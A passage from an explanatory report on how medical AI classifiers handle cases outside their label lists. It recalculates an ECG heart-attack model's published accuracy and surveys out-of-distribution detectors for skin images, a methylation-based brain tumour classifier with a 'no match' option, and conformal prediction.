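We can recalculate the results from the published counts, including the 314 as patients without an OMI. That gives 447 negatives (133 + 314), of whom the model cleared 227 (106 + 121) and flagged 220 (27 + 193).

| Measure | As published | With the 314 as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.8% (1,948 of 2,076) | 93.8% (1,948 of 2,076) |
| Specificity | 79.7% (106 of 133) | 50.8% (227 of 447) |
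| PPV | 98.6% (1,948 of 1,975) | 89.9% (1,948 of 2,168) |
| Negative predictive value | 45.3% (106 of 234) | 63.9% (227 of 355) |

In the recalculation, the model clears only about half of the patients without a culprit artery. The drop in PPV looks smaller but matters clinically, because one flagged patient in ten has no culprit artery, compared with about one in 73 by the published figure. The negative predictive value rises because the 121 cleared patients now count as correct. The AUROC would probably fall, but it can't be recalculated without each patient's score.

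However, counting all 314 as plain errors is harsh, because many of them were seriously ill with heart disease. Within 30 days 10% had died, compared with 6.3% of the patients with a culprit artery and 3.9% of those with neither finding, although these differences fell just short of statistical significance. Sharkey and colleagues also argue that only an angiogram can reliably distinguish MINOCA, takotsubo syndrome and heart inflammation from a blocked artery. Sending a takotsubo patient for an angiogram may therefore be right even though the model's diagnosis is wrong.

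Taken to its limit, that argument means counting all 314 as patients the model should have flagged. Specificity then returns to 79.7%, but the model has missed another 121 people, so sensitivity falls to 89.6% (2,141 of 2,390). Leaving the group out therefore makes the model look better under either reading. A fairer score would require a doctor to decide whether each patient needed an urgent angiogram, which the study did not attempt.

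The exclusion is defensible for measuring how well the model separates clear heart attacks from clear false alarms, but much harder to defend for the PPV, which Sharkey and colleagues define as the probability that a flagged patient has a heart attack with a culprit artery. That probability was 89.9% for the people in this study. To their credit, they report the counts needed to calculate it, and their abstract gives the flag rates for three of the omitted conditions.

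### Patients who fit no group

None of the three groups covers patients with normal troponin and a culprit artery. The man with lung cancer in the 2017 case may be one of these patients, since he had normal troponin and a stented artery. If his cardiologists had recorded the narrowing in that artery as a culprit, he would not fit any group. Otherwise, he would be among the 133, and a flag on his ECG would count as a false positive. In the training data, he could have counted as a true OMI, because the definition does not require a troponin result when an acute culprit has reduced blood flow.

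Cooper and colleagues used a rule that does cover him. They studied emergency activations at a Houston hospital and counted an activation as correct only if the patient had both an acute culprit artery and a positive troponin test. If flow through the artery was normal, the troponin level had to be much higher. Under that rule he is a false positive, whatever his cardiologists thought of the narrowing. Of the 118 false positives in Houston, 18 also had an artery opened by catheter.

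The study by Sharkey and colleagues also left out anyone whose emergency catheterisation a cardiologist cancelled beforehand. It would not have included the patient with oesophageal cancer whose doctors called off the procedure after an ultrasound scan. A count drawn from such a registry therefore omits the tumours that doctors catch before the procedure, which may well be the ones with the most obvious clues.

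### Tests that kept the false alarms in

Cooper and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they included every type of false alarm when calculating specificity. Of 454 activations over two years, they excluded 150, nearly half of them because the ECG was missing, and analysed 304. The model detected 166 of 186 true OMIs (89.2% sensitivity) and correctly ruled out OMI in 86 of the 118 false-positive activations (72.9% specificity), with an AUROC of 0.884. On the same ECGs, the standard STEMI criteria had a sensitivity of 68.3% and a specificity of 51.7%.

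The model was more reliable on some mimics than on others. It cleared 15 of 17 patients with a thickened heart wall and all seven with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system that distorts the ECG. But it cleared only nine of 16 patients resuscitated from cardiac arrest, five of 14 whose ST changes had no clear explanation, and one of four with a coronary artery in spasm. Cooper and colleagues point out that an ECG can show that the full thickness of the heart wall is short of blood, but not why.

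The gap between 72.9% in Houston and the recalculated 50.8% is probably due more to differences in the patients than to the model. In the recalculation, 70% of the negatives had raised troponin, and many had an illness that closely resembles a heart attack. The Houston negatives included more people with a familiar harmless pattern.

*Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* summarises the results of a registry study by Herman, Mumma and colleagues (2025), which covered 1,032 consecutive patients sent for emergency treatment at three American centres. Of these, 601 had a true STEMI and 431 had a mimic. The model identified 92% of the true cases, compared with 71% for the usual reading of the ECG, and reduced false activations from 42% to 8%.

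The 8% and the 42% are both shares of all 1,032 patients. The 42% is the 431 mimics divided by 1,032. The model must have flagged about 82 of those mimics, which is 7.9% of all patients but 19% of the mimics, so its specificity is 81%. Mistaking the 7.9% for the usual false-positive rate, which is 100% minus the specificity, would give a specificity of 92%. Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* also gives 81%, but as the reduction in false positives. The two percentages match because doctors had activated the emergency procedure for all 431 mimics.

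According to the same product page, the model has 100% sensitivity for heart attacks that meet the standard STEMI criteria. In support of this, Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* that the model found all 68 such patients at a New York hospital when they accepted its medium-confidence detections as well as its high-confidence ones. But in the larger study, a cardiologist reread the ECGs from the 128 heart attacks the model missed and found that 57 showed enough ST elevation to justify emergency catheterisation.

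One sentence in the New York study's abstract reports that the model found 115 of 142 OMIs at high confidence, which is 81%, but gives the sensitivity as 90.0%. The other figures in the sentence fit the count of 115, so 81% is almost certainly correct.

For heart inflammation, the company's success rate of 95.0% seems to conflict with the study by Sharkey and colleagues, in which the model flagged 67% of 27 patients. Both may be accurate. The 27 had raised troponin, and the people treating them had already taken them for STEMI patients, so their ECGs probably looked more like a heart attack than those of most patients with heart inflammation. Hellerman and colleagues found four patients with pericarditis among the 16 false STEMIs that the model cleared, so the model can be right even when an ECG meets the STEMI criteria. The high overall success rate is still weak evidence of how well the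 model handles the patients a doctor most needs help with.

### In an ordinary emergency department

The studies of emergency activations begin after someone has suspected a heart attack. In *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) tested the model much earlier in care, on 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. They did not exclude anyone based on their final diagnosis. Only 467 people (1.9%) had an OMI.

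Of the 480 people the model flagged, 243 had an OMI, 133 had another kind of heart attack and 104 had no heart attack. Its specificity was 99% and its PPV was 51%. The specificity is much higher than in the catheterisation studies because most people with chest pain don't have an ECG that resembles a heart attack. Any flagged patient with a tumour would be among the 104, but Lindow and colleagues don't break that group down by diagnosis.

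The model's sensitivity was only 52%, compared with 23% for the standard criteria. Ambulance crews had taken patients with an obvious STEMI straight to specialist care, which left the departments with the harder cases. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the model would have found 57 more OMIs, but false alarms would have risen from 237 to 818.

This is the strongest evidence for using the model in an emergency department, because the patients resemble those a doctor sees there and the model found twice as many blocked arteries as the usual rules. But a flag alone does not establish that a patient has an OMI. About half the flagged patients did not have one, even though all of them had chest pain, as the model's intended patients do.

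### Company ties and approval

People with a financial interest in the model took part in several of these studies. Robert Herman, co-founder and chief medical officer of Powerful Medical, led the registry study and is an author of both the American study of 2,523 patients and the Swedish one. Stephen Smith, the physician who thought of pericarditis in the feeding-tube case, and Pendell Meyers are also authors of the American and Swedish studies, and each holds stock options or shares in the company.

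There were safeguards against bias. The American College of Cardiology Foundation paid for the study by Sharkey and colleagues, and Swedish public and charitable grants paid for the one by Lindow and colleagues. The company ran the model for the Swedish and Houston studies without knowing the patients' diagnoses, so it could not have adjusted the results to match them. But blinding does not prevent bias in choosing which patients to count, and in the study of 2,523 patients that choice changed the specificity by 29 percentage points.

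Queen of Hearts is sold in Europe as a Class IIb medical device, a category for fairly high-risk products. In September 2026, Powerful Medical (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted the product De Novo authorisation, a route for new types of device. According to the company, the American version alerts clinicians to ECG findings that suggest an urgent acute coronary syndrome. That target is broader than an OMI, so some flags on the 314 omitted patients might now count as correct, although a flag on a patient with a tumour and open arteries would still be wrong.

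The model's range of possible answers has also grown. The company's product page shows separate scores for a heart attack equivalent to a STEMI, a high-risk heart attack without the defining ST elevation, and a shortage of blood in the inner layer of the heart wall. All three are problems of blood supply, so the model still has no score for a tumour.

The accuracy studies don't show whether patients live longer when doctors use the model. A randomised trial called DIFOCCULT-3 has enrolled 6,000 people in Turkey to find out, and its main outcome combines deaths and hospital readmissions over one year. In October 2025, Powerful Medical (2025) reported favourable secondary results from randomised research and said it expected long-term survival data in 2026. Even a clear benefit across 6,000 patients would tell us little about a mimic as rare as a tumour.

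## A skin-disease classifier shown diseases it had never seen

A developer who cannot add a label for every disease might instead add a detector that scores how unfamiliar a patient's data are and withholds the diagnosis when the score is too high. Dermatology is a good field for testing this idea because a few skin conditions account for most cases and many rare ones account for the rest.

### Keeping the rare diseases apart

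*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy et al., 2021) reports an unusually careful test. About 80% of its skin cases came from 26 common conditions, and the other 20% came from 199 rare ones. The researchers wanted a classifier that could name the 26 and withhold a diagnosis for everything else, because none of the rare conditions had enough cases for reliable training.

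The developers divided the rare conditions into three groups with no overlap: 68 for training, 66 for validation (comparing versions of the model and picking one) and 65 for the final test. If the same rare disease had appeared in both training and test, the model could have passed by recognising that disease, which would not help a patient whose disease was missing from the data. Overlap between validation and test would have caused a milder version of the same problem, because the developers might have picked the version that happened to do well on the shared diseases. The 65 test conditions, several of them cancers, therefore represent the unfamiliar diseases that future patients might have.

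These are near-OOD cases, which are harder than those in many tests of detectors because the differences between skin conditions are much subtler. Google's *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2022), a plain-language account of the same research, gives an example of an easier test, in which a model learns from small photographs of everyday objects and is then shown pictures of house numbers.

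### An output for every rare disease

Roy and colleagues gave each of the 68 rare diseases in the training data its own output instead of grouping them into one category called "other". A single category would be hard to learn because a blister and a lump, for example, may have nothing in common except that both are rare. The model returns 94 percentages, 26 for familiar conditions and 68 for rare ones, and the sum of the 68 is its unfamiliarity score. The tool abstains if this score is high, so the model doesn't need to name the rare disease correctly.

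To train it, they used what they call a hierarchical outlier detection loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and this one has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_y \;-\; \lambda \log P_{\text{side}}$$

Here $p_y$ is the share the model gives to the correct disease, $P_{\text{side}}$ is the total share it gives to the correct side (all the familiar conditions or all the rare ones), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part.

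Suppose a training patient has a rare disease, and the model gives that disease 20%, the other rare diseases 50% and the familiar ones 30%. The first part of the loss is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61, and the second is $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36 before weighting. If the model instead gives the other rare diseases 10% and the familiar ones 70%, the first part is still 1.61, but the second rises to 1.20. The second part therefore penalises the model much more for mistaking a rare disease for a familiar one than for confusing it with another rare disease. If this works as hoped, the model will also give most of the probability to the rare diseases when it sees a disease from outside the 94.

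### What the result means for 100 patients

The best version, an ensemble of several models, had an AUROC of 0.830 at telling the 65 unseen diseases from the familiar conditions. That is well above chance, but AUROC measures how well the ensemble ranks cases, and a clinic has to act on a cut-off.

Researchers often report the false positive rate at a cut-off that gives a true positive rate of 95%, or FPR95. For the best ensemble it was 61.4%. Roy and colleagues do not state whether "positive" means a rare disease or a familiar one, and the consequences for patients would be very different. In the proportions of their collection, 100 patients would include 80 with familiar diseases and 20 with rare ones. If "positive" means rare, the detector catches 19 of the 20 rare cases but needlessly turns away 49 of the 80 familiar ones. If "positive" means familiar, it correctly lets through 76 of the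 80 familiar cases, but also 12 of the 20 rare ones, and those 12 patients are told they have a disease they don't have.

Both clinics could be running the same detector at different cut-offs. To see the trade-off, suppose the unfamiliarity score follows a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for familiar conditions and 1.35 for rare ones. These invented curves give an AUROC of 0.83, the same as the real ensemble's.

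Roy and colleagues also assign a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 0.5 to a needless abstention, and 1 to a wrong diagnosis, which includes giving a rare disease any familiar label. The table applies these penalties to the invented curves, then raises the penalty for a missed rare disease to 5. For simplicity, it leaves out cases where the classifier would confuse one familiar condition with another.

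| Flag if the score is above | Rare cases caught, of 20 | Familiar cases flagged, of 80 | Total cost, a miss costing 1 | Total cost, a miss costing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 19 | 49 | 25.5 | 29.5 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 25 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 13 | 13.5 | 41.5 |
| 1.6 | 8 | 4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |

The cut-offs of −0.3 and 1.6 reproduce the two readings of the published figure almost exactly. If a missed disease is counted as only twice as bad as a needless referral, the cautious cut-off of −0.3 is worse than having no detector, because its 49 false alarms outweigh the 19 diseases it catches. If a miss is counted as ten times as bad, that cut-off is the best in the table. Ten times seems closer to the truth for a cancer labelled as a harmless rash. But a clinic using this cut-off would refer 68 of every 100 patients, so it would have little use for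 the classifier, and its staff would probably begin to ignore the warnings.

### Softmax confidence and energy

Roy and colleagues had rare diseases to train on. Most detectors do without them and work from a classifier that already exists.

The oldest approach takes the highest softmax percentage and abstains when it is low:

$$C(x) = \max_i \, p_i$$

Gupta and Monga (2026), in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification*, reject a scan if the highest share, $C(x)$, is below 0.80 or if the entropy, $H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is above 1.0. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and rises as the probabilities become more even. Both checks are calculated from the softmax output, so they cannot recover information that softmax discards. The ECG of the woman in the invented case would pass both, with a highest share of 0.94 and an entropy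 of 0.27.

The energy score goes back to the raw scores $s_i$:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{s_i}$$

An input with low energy counts as familiar. The two traces in the heart tool's worked example had identical percentages, but the woman's trace has an energy of −4.07, while the trace that scored badly on everything has an energy of 5.93. An energy cut-off between those values would stop the second trace, which softmax confidence cannot do, but it would still let the woman's through.

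On real images, energy does modestly better than softmax confidence. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, compared the two methods on a collection of 198 skin conditions, of which the classifier had learned 40. Softmax confidence detected the other 158 with an AUROC of 0.690, and energy with 0.707. On a second skin collection, the AUROCs were 0.734 and 0.748. There the classifier had learned four kinds of lesion, including moles and melanoma, and the four it had not learned included two common skin cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma.

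### Distance from the training cases

Before a neural network computes its scores, it boils the image down to a list of numbers called features. A distance-based detector compares a new patient's features with those of the training patients. For each class it takes the average features $\mu_c$, and it measures how far away the new case lies with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$M_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

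Here $f(x)$ is the new patient's list of features, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, both individually and together. With a single feature, the distance is the number of spreads between the patient's value and the class average. If heart-attack traces average 10 on some feature with a spread of 2, a trace with a value of 16 is 3 spreads away. The detector flags a case when its distance from every class exceeds a limit, which Gupta and Monga set at 80.

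Because an average is a crude summary of thousands of patients, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, compare the new image with the training images themselves. For each new patient, they train a fresh network to separate that one image from the training set and count the rounds of training this takes. An image with something unusual in it separates quickly, while an ordinary one takes longer because many training images resemble it. Training stops once the network has classified the new image correctly five times in a row and classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly. The best version compares the new image only with training images from the class that the classifier predicted. The hospital and the developer exchange only the network's internal numbers, so no patient's image has to leave either site.

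A network can memorise a single picture almost at once, whether or not the picture is unusual. Wagner and colleagues therefore crop and flip the image at random during training, which raised the AUROC on skin images by about 0.14. The final AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.615 for softmax confidence. The unfamiliar feature was a ruler in the skin images, a pacemaker in the X-rays and text on the scan in the ultrasound test. A mole photographed beside a ruler still has a correct label on the classifier's list, so these results show that the method can detect foreign objects, but not how well it would detect a disease missing from that list.

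The method also takes 40 seconds to four minutes per image. A skin clinic could wait that long, but the delay would frustrate a team deciding whether to perform an emergency catheterisation.

### Rebuilding the image, or adding noise to it

Other detectors model what ordinary images look like, without reference to any diagnosis. A reconstruction method trains a network to redraw familiar images and measures the error, for instance as $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, where $x$ is the image and $\hat{x}$ is the redrawn version. A network trained only on healthy tissue should redraw a tumour poorly, producing a large error. Sometimes it redraws the tumour accurately, and the detector misses it because the error is small.

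A related approach, which estimates how probable an image is and flags the improbable ones, can fail badly. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, tested one such model, GLOW, on skin images mixed with other kinds of medical images. Its AUROC was 0.237, far below chance, so it usually rated the other images as more probable than the skin images.

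Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. They add noise to the patient's image in five small steps and record the network's estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_t$, at each one. The anomaly score combines the total of these estimates with the total of their changes from step to step:

$$s(x) = \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{5} \epsilon_t \Big\rVert_3 + \Big\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{5} \frac{\partial \epsilon_t}{\partial t} \Big\rVert_3$$

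The double bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers. The detector flags an image whose score would be unusual among familiar images. It doesn't have to redraw the image, so it takes 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for a reconstruction method.

The images a network is trained on matter a good deal. A network trained on about 90,000 images of tissue slides reached an AUROC of 0.896 in telling unlisted kinds of blood cell from listed ones, slightly better than one trained on images of blood cells (0.886). A network trained on everyday photographs reached only 0.597.

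### Near cases against far ones

Abdi et al. and Wagner et al. both tested near and far inputs separately. For the skin classifier, the near inputs were images of conditions left out of training, and the far inputs were other kinds of medical images. For the classifier that picked out dividing cells in tumour tissue, the near inputs were slides that differed in cancer type, staining or scanner, and the far inputs came from quite different medical tests.

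| Detector | Images | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Tumour tissue | 0.552 | 0.811 | Wagner and colleagues |
| Mahalanobis distance | Tumour tissue | 0.632 | 0.904 | Wagner and colleagues |
| DIsoN | Tumour tissue | 0.690 | 0.983 | Wagner and colleagues |
| Diffusion trajectory | Skin | 0.773 | 0.991 | Abdi and colleagues |
| Diffusion trajectory | Average of six collections | 0.833 | 0.937 | Abdi and colleagues |

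Scores on far inputs have risen so fast that there is little room left for improvement, while scores on near inputs remain in the range that Roy and colleagues reached in 2021. The scores come from different images, so they can't be used to rank the methods against each other or against the 2021 ensemble. The pattern also has exceptions, such as lung X-rays from a Covid-19 collection, where the diffusion method scored higher on near inputs (0.893) than on far ones (0.707).

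### How an easy test misleads

A detector can appear almost perfect if the only unfamiliar images in its test are very different from its training data. Gupta and Monga built a brain-scan classifier that assigns one of four labels, three for types of tumour and one for "no tumor". Their detector first rejects colour images, then applies the checks on confidence, entropy and distance. They tested it on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images (photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures) and reported 99% accuracy.

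The colour check alone scored 97%. It averages the differences between the red, green and blue values in an image and rejects any image where that average is 20 or more, so it uses no information about brains. The published rates for the separate stages don't quite combine into 99%, but the discrepancy is a few images at most. A proper MRI of a patient with a brain abscess is grey, so it would always pass this check. The test included no such scan, so it is unknown whether the later checks would reject it.

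Gupta and Monga acknowledge that the test was small and left out harder inputs. They give other types of scan and damaged MRI images as examples of what to add, but not a clean MRI showing an unlisted disease.

Detecting images very unlike those a classifier was built for may not require sophisticated methods. The medical AI company VUNO tested this in *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), using 61,143 images that included standard colour photographs of the retina, other retinal scans and chest X-rays. It compared a neural network with a much simpler program that takes 39 measurements, such as how round the picture is and whether its corners are dark, and passes them to a set of decision trees. Both had an AUROC of 1.000. On images from outside collections, the simple program at its fastest setting was right 99.9% of the time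 and took 31 milliseconds per image, about a sixth of the network's time. The outside results may be slightly too high for both programs, since the paper lists the same collections of skin and bowel images in its training material and its outside test.

A filter like this is worth having because it would have stopped the bowel cancer detector from reporting cancer in an image of a hospital ceiling. But a photograph of an eye with an unlisted disease has the same round shape and dark corners as the others, and VUNO did not test any such photographs.

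Other papers also report a shortage of hard tests. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which studies diseases of apple leaves, reports that most detection methods are tested only on small collections of similar-looking images, and it treats near-OOD inputs as the most challenging in practice. In human dermatology, *Mind the Rarities* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks still mostly cover common conditions. It offers a new collection with 6,354 rare cases, which gives developers much more material for repeating the 2021 experiment on newer models.

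### Asking a doctor about one case in twenty

If the image and the training data are not enough, a detector can learn from new cases. Ye and colleagues designed CHILD to do this by having a physician review at most 5% of cases as they arrive. The physician gives a diagnosis or states whether the case falls within the tool's intended scope, and the system stores the answer with the image's features.

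CHILD sits on top of an existing detector whose score is high for familiar cases. It keeps a running estimate of the boundary between low and high scores and asks about cases just on the familiar side of it, because the costliest error is to accept an unlisted disease. Each answer then shifts the scores $s$ of later patients:

$$s_{\text{final}} = s + 0.08\,(\delta + H)$$

Here $\delta$ is the new case's similarity to the closest reviewed familiar case minus its similarity to the closest reviewed unfamiliar one. If the closest match overall has a similarity of at least 0.8, $H$ is 1 when that match is familiar and −1 when it is unfamiliar. Otherwise $H$ is 0. Suppose a new lesion has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest reviewed case of an unlisted disease and 0.6 to the closest familiar one. Then $\delta$ is −0.3, $H$ is −1, and the score drops by about 0.10.

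Across four collections of medical images, this raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819 and cut the average FPR95 from 72.6% to 60.3%. Most of the AUROC gain came from having the answers rather than from how CHILD selected the cases, since the AUROC was still 0.814 when the cases were chosen at random and the answers were used in the same way.

The average also doesn't show how much the gain differed between collections. On the skin collection with four unlisted kinds of lesion, the AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.821. On the one with 158 unlisted conditions, it rose only from 0.749 to 0.762, probably because an answer helps only when a similar case appears later, and most of the 158 conditions seldom recur. The long tail that Roy and colleagues studied and the list of illnesses that can disturb an ECG both look like the second collection.

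No physician took part in the experiment. The answers came from the collections' own labels, which are more reliable than a busy doctor's opinion of a rare disease. The doctor in the invented case believed the woman was having a heart attack, so if CHILD had prompted him to check her trace, he might have confirmed it as familiar. The system would then have treated the next similar trace as slightly more familiar.

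### When the image holds no answer

A sceptic could object that better detectors would not solve the problem, because an unlisted disease can look exactly like a listed one, as the invented woman's trace may have done. Even partial overlap between the images limits how high the AUROC can go, and the figures for near inputs may already be close to that limit.

The objection is certainly right about some patients, but it doesn't explain all the near-OOD results. CHILD provides the best evidence of this. On slides of bowel tissue, answers taken from the collection's labels raised the AUROC from 0.837 to 0.940 with the same images and the same network. The features must already have contained the information needed to tell those cases apart, and the original detector was failing to use it. For the collection with 158 unlisted skin conditions, the answers helped so little that either explanation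 fits. One way to find out would be to show specialists only the same photographs. If they could pick out the unlisted diseases, the detectors would have room to improve. Otherwise, the clinic would need a biopsy or the patient's history.

Even when two diseases look identical, a tool could report the uncertainty better than the heart tool does. Suppose that one in ten traces of a certain shape came from a tumour and the rest from heart attacks. A tool that had learned from enough of both could return 90% for heart attack and 10% for tumour, which might prompt a doctor to do an ultrasound. The tool would need a label for the tumour, though, and somebody would first have to collect the traces.

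## A brain-tumour classifier that can answer "no match"

Brain-tumour researchers have already collected examples of many rare diseases in this way. About 100 types of brain and spinal cord tumour are known, and pathologists examining the same tissue under a microscope often disagree about the type. Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, built a classifier from at least eight examples of each class. It is a narrow tool with a closed list of labels, but it returns "no match" if no label's score reaches a set minimum.

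### From a tumour sample to a score

DNA methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to DNA. According to *Methylation Profiling in Diffuse Gliomas*, these tags are stable and help control which genes are active. A tumour's tags reflect both the type of cell it grew from and the changes that came with the cancer, so their pattern can identify the type of tumour. Laboratories can read this pattern even from small or poor-quality samples.

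Capper and colleagues recorded the DNA methylation pattern of 2,801 reference samples and sorted them into 91 classes, 82 for tumours and nine for control tissue. They then trained a random forest of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree assigns a sample to one of the 91 classes through a series of yes-or-no questions about how heavily particular DNA sites are methylated. The trees differ because the program built each one from a different random selection of samples and sites. The raw score for a class is the share of trees that assign the sample to it.

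Raw scores are hard to compare between classes. Suppose true members of one class usually get votes from 80% of the trees, while true members of another, which closely resembles several others, usually get only 45%. A raw score of 0.5 would be weak evidence for the first class and strong evidence for the second. Capper and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that converts raw scores into probabilities. They fitted it to scores from forests that had not been trained on the sample being scored, because a forest gives its own training samples scores that are too high.

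The converted scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the label is right. Among samples scoring about 0.9, roughly 90% should have the right label. The softmax formula does not ensure that the heart tool's 94% is calibrated in this way.

But even after calibration, the classifier can only score a tumour against the 91 classes it knows. The second model also ends in a softmax step, so the 91 calibrated scores always add up to 1, even for a tumour that belongs to none of the classes. The classifier returns "no match" for such a tumour only if the scores are spread over several classes and none reaches the minimum.

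The classifier can also match a tumour to a family of closely related classes without naming the exact class. Most of its errors were confusions within eight such families, so Capper and colleagues add up the scores within each one. If two related classes score 0.48 and 0.47, their family scores 0.95 and counts as a match, but neither class reaches the 0.5 needed to name it, so the pathologist learns only the family.

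### A cut-off applied to 1,000 samples

To choose the minimum score, Capper and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly training the classifier on two-thirds of the reference samples and testing it on the rest. With related classes grouped into families, the highest-scoring label was wrong for 1.14% of samples, or about 11 in 1,000.

They published results for two cut-offs. A cut-off of 0.836 gave the best balance, keeping 93.4% of the correct labels and stopping 93.8% of the wrong ones. A cut-off of 0.958 stopped all the wrong labels but kept only 82.7% of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 samples.

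| Lowest score accepted | Correct labels reported | Wrong labels reported | Correct labels withheld | Wrong labels withheld | Cases left to the pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 989 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.836 | 924 | 1 | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| 0.958 | 818 | 0 | 171 | 11 | 182 |

The first cut-off avoids ten errors but causes 65 needless referrals. The stricter one avoids one more error but causes 106 more needless referrals, so it is worth using only if a wrong label does more harm than 106 needless referrals. That is conceivable for a brain tumour. Capper and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.9, between the two, because samples from ordinary practice contain less tumour and score slightly lower than the reference samples.

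The perfect result at 0.958 is based on only about 32 wrong labels (1.14% of 2,801 samples). A cut-off that stops all 32 could still miss up to about 9% of future wrong labels. More importantly, every sample in this test belonged to a class on the list, so the table can't show how many unlisted tumours would get past either cut-off.

Later papers sometimes overstate how well the threshold performs. *DNA methylation as a diagnostic tool* links the 0.9 threshold to a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 99.9%, but Capper and colleagues report those figures for taking the highest score without any threshold.

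### What happened to 1,104 tumours

Capper and colleagues then ran the classifier on tumours as they arrived for diagnosis, while pathologists examined the same tumours without seeing its results. Of 1,155 tumours, 51 were unsuitable, mostly because the sample contained too little tumour. The other 1,104 fell into four groups.

| Result | Tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match, in agreement with the pathologist | 838 | 76% |
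| Match, and the pathologist's diagnosis changed | 129 | 12% |
| Match, but the disagreement remained and the pathologist's diagnosis stood | 10 | 1% |
| No match | 127 | 12% |

The new diagnosis changed the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, in 92 of the 129 patients. The grade rose in 53 and fell in 39. Five other centres that had adopted the method changed the diagnosis in 12% of their 401 cases, ranging from 6% to 25% between centres.

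The pathologists used further genetic tests to re-examine the 139 tumours on which they and the classifier disagreed. The results are good evidence that many of the original diagnoses were wrong. But the pathologists did not re-examine the 838 tumours on which they and the classifier agreed in the same way, so an error that both made would have gone unnoticed.

Capper and colleagues investigated the 127 "no match" tumours by drawing a map that places samples with similar methylation close together. Most of the matched tumours lay among the reference samples. Many of the unmatched ones lay at the edge of a class or well away from all of them, often next to one another, which suggested rare types that nobody had described. Two neighbouring samples, both from young girls, had many extra copies of the same short stretch of chromosome 6. No other tumour in the study had these extra copies. The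 stretch contains five protein-coding genes, including PLAGL1.

The newest version of the classifier has a class for embryonal tumours with extra copies of genes from the PLAG family, which includes PLAGL1. The two girls' tumours probably fit this class. If the first version had forced every sample into a class, their tumours would have been recorded as unusual cases of another tumour type.

### The 2026 version

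Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026) describe that version, 12.8, in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification*. They trained it on 7,495 samples and doubled the number of classes to 184, which they call subclasses. Laboratories around the world had uploaded more than 160,000 profiles to the project's website, and the developers searched the unmatched ones for groups that might be new diseases.

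In cross-validation, the classifier assigned the correct subclass 95% of the time. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers, was 0.028 (0 is perfect). Sill and colleagues take this as a sign of excellent calibration, but their direct comparison of predicted and observed rates is better evidence, because a low Brier score can also come from high accuracy. The recommended cut-off is still 0.9, but it now applies to families.

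The new version's results also showed that "no match" had not always meant a new disease. The new version gave 97,213 samples a score of at least 0.7, and the old version had scored 17,464 of these below 0.7. About a quarter of those 17,464 turned out to be well-known types of glioma, a common group of brain tumours, that the old version had failed to recognise. The comparison favours the new version because it includes that version's training data and excludes every sample that the new version scored below 0.7.

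Adding labels gets slower as the remaining diseases get rarer. Sill and colleagues estimate that at about 1,236 new samples a month, collecting ten more cases of a typical rare subclass would take 2.9 years. They think few distinct types remain undiscovered, but don't rule out that there are more. Several of the developers, including Sill, founded and part-own Heidelberg Epignostix, the company that sells the classifier. Gesundheitsindustrie BW, a German health-industry site, reports that the company has offered it worldwide as a diagnostic tool since 2022.

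### Several labels with a stated error rate

A cut-off gives one label or none, whereas conformal prediction gives a set of labels that will contain the right one at a rate the developer chooses, called the coverage. For 95% coverage, the developer sets the error rate $\alpha$ to 0.05.

The usual method starts with $n$ patients whose diagnoses are known and who played no part in training. For each one, the developer computes how badly the model did on the true diagnosis:

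$$r_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the patient's data, $y_i$ is the true diagnosis and $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability the model gave it. The developer sorts these values from smallest to largest and picks the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 patients and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th. If we call this value $q$, the set for a new patient is

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q \,\}$$

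If $q$ is 0.70, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A patient whose probabilities are 92% for one lung cancer and 8% for another gets only the first label, while a patient with 60% and 40% gets both.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient is drawn from the same source as the other 99, her value of $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and in that case her true diagnosis is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model needs larger sets, which give the doctor less information.

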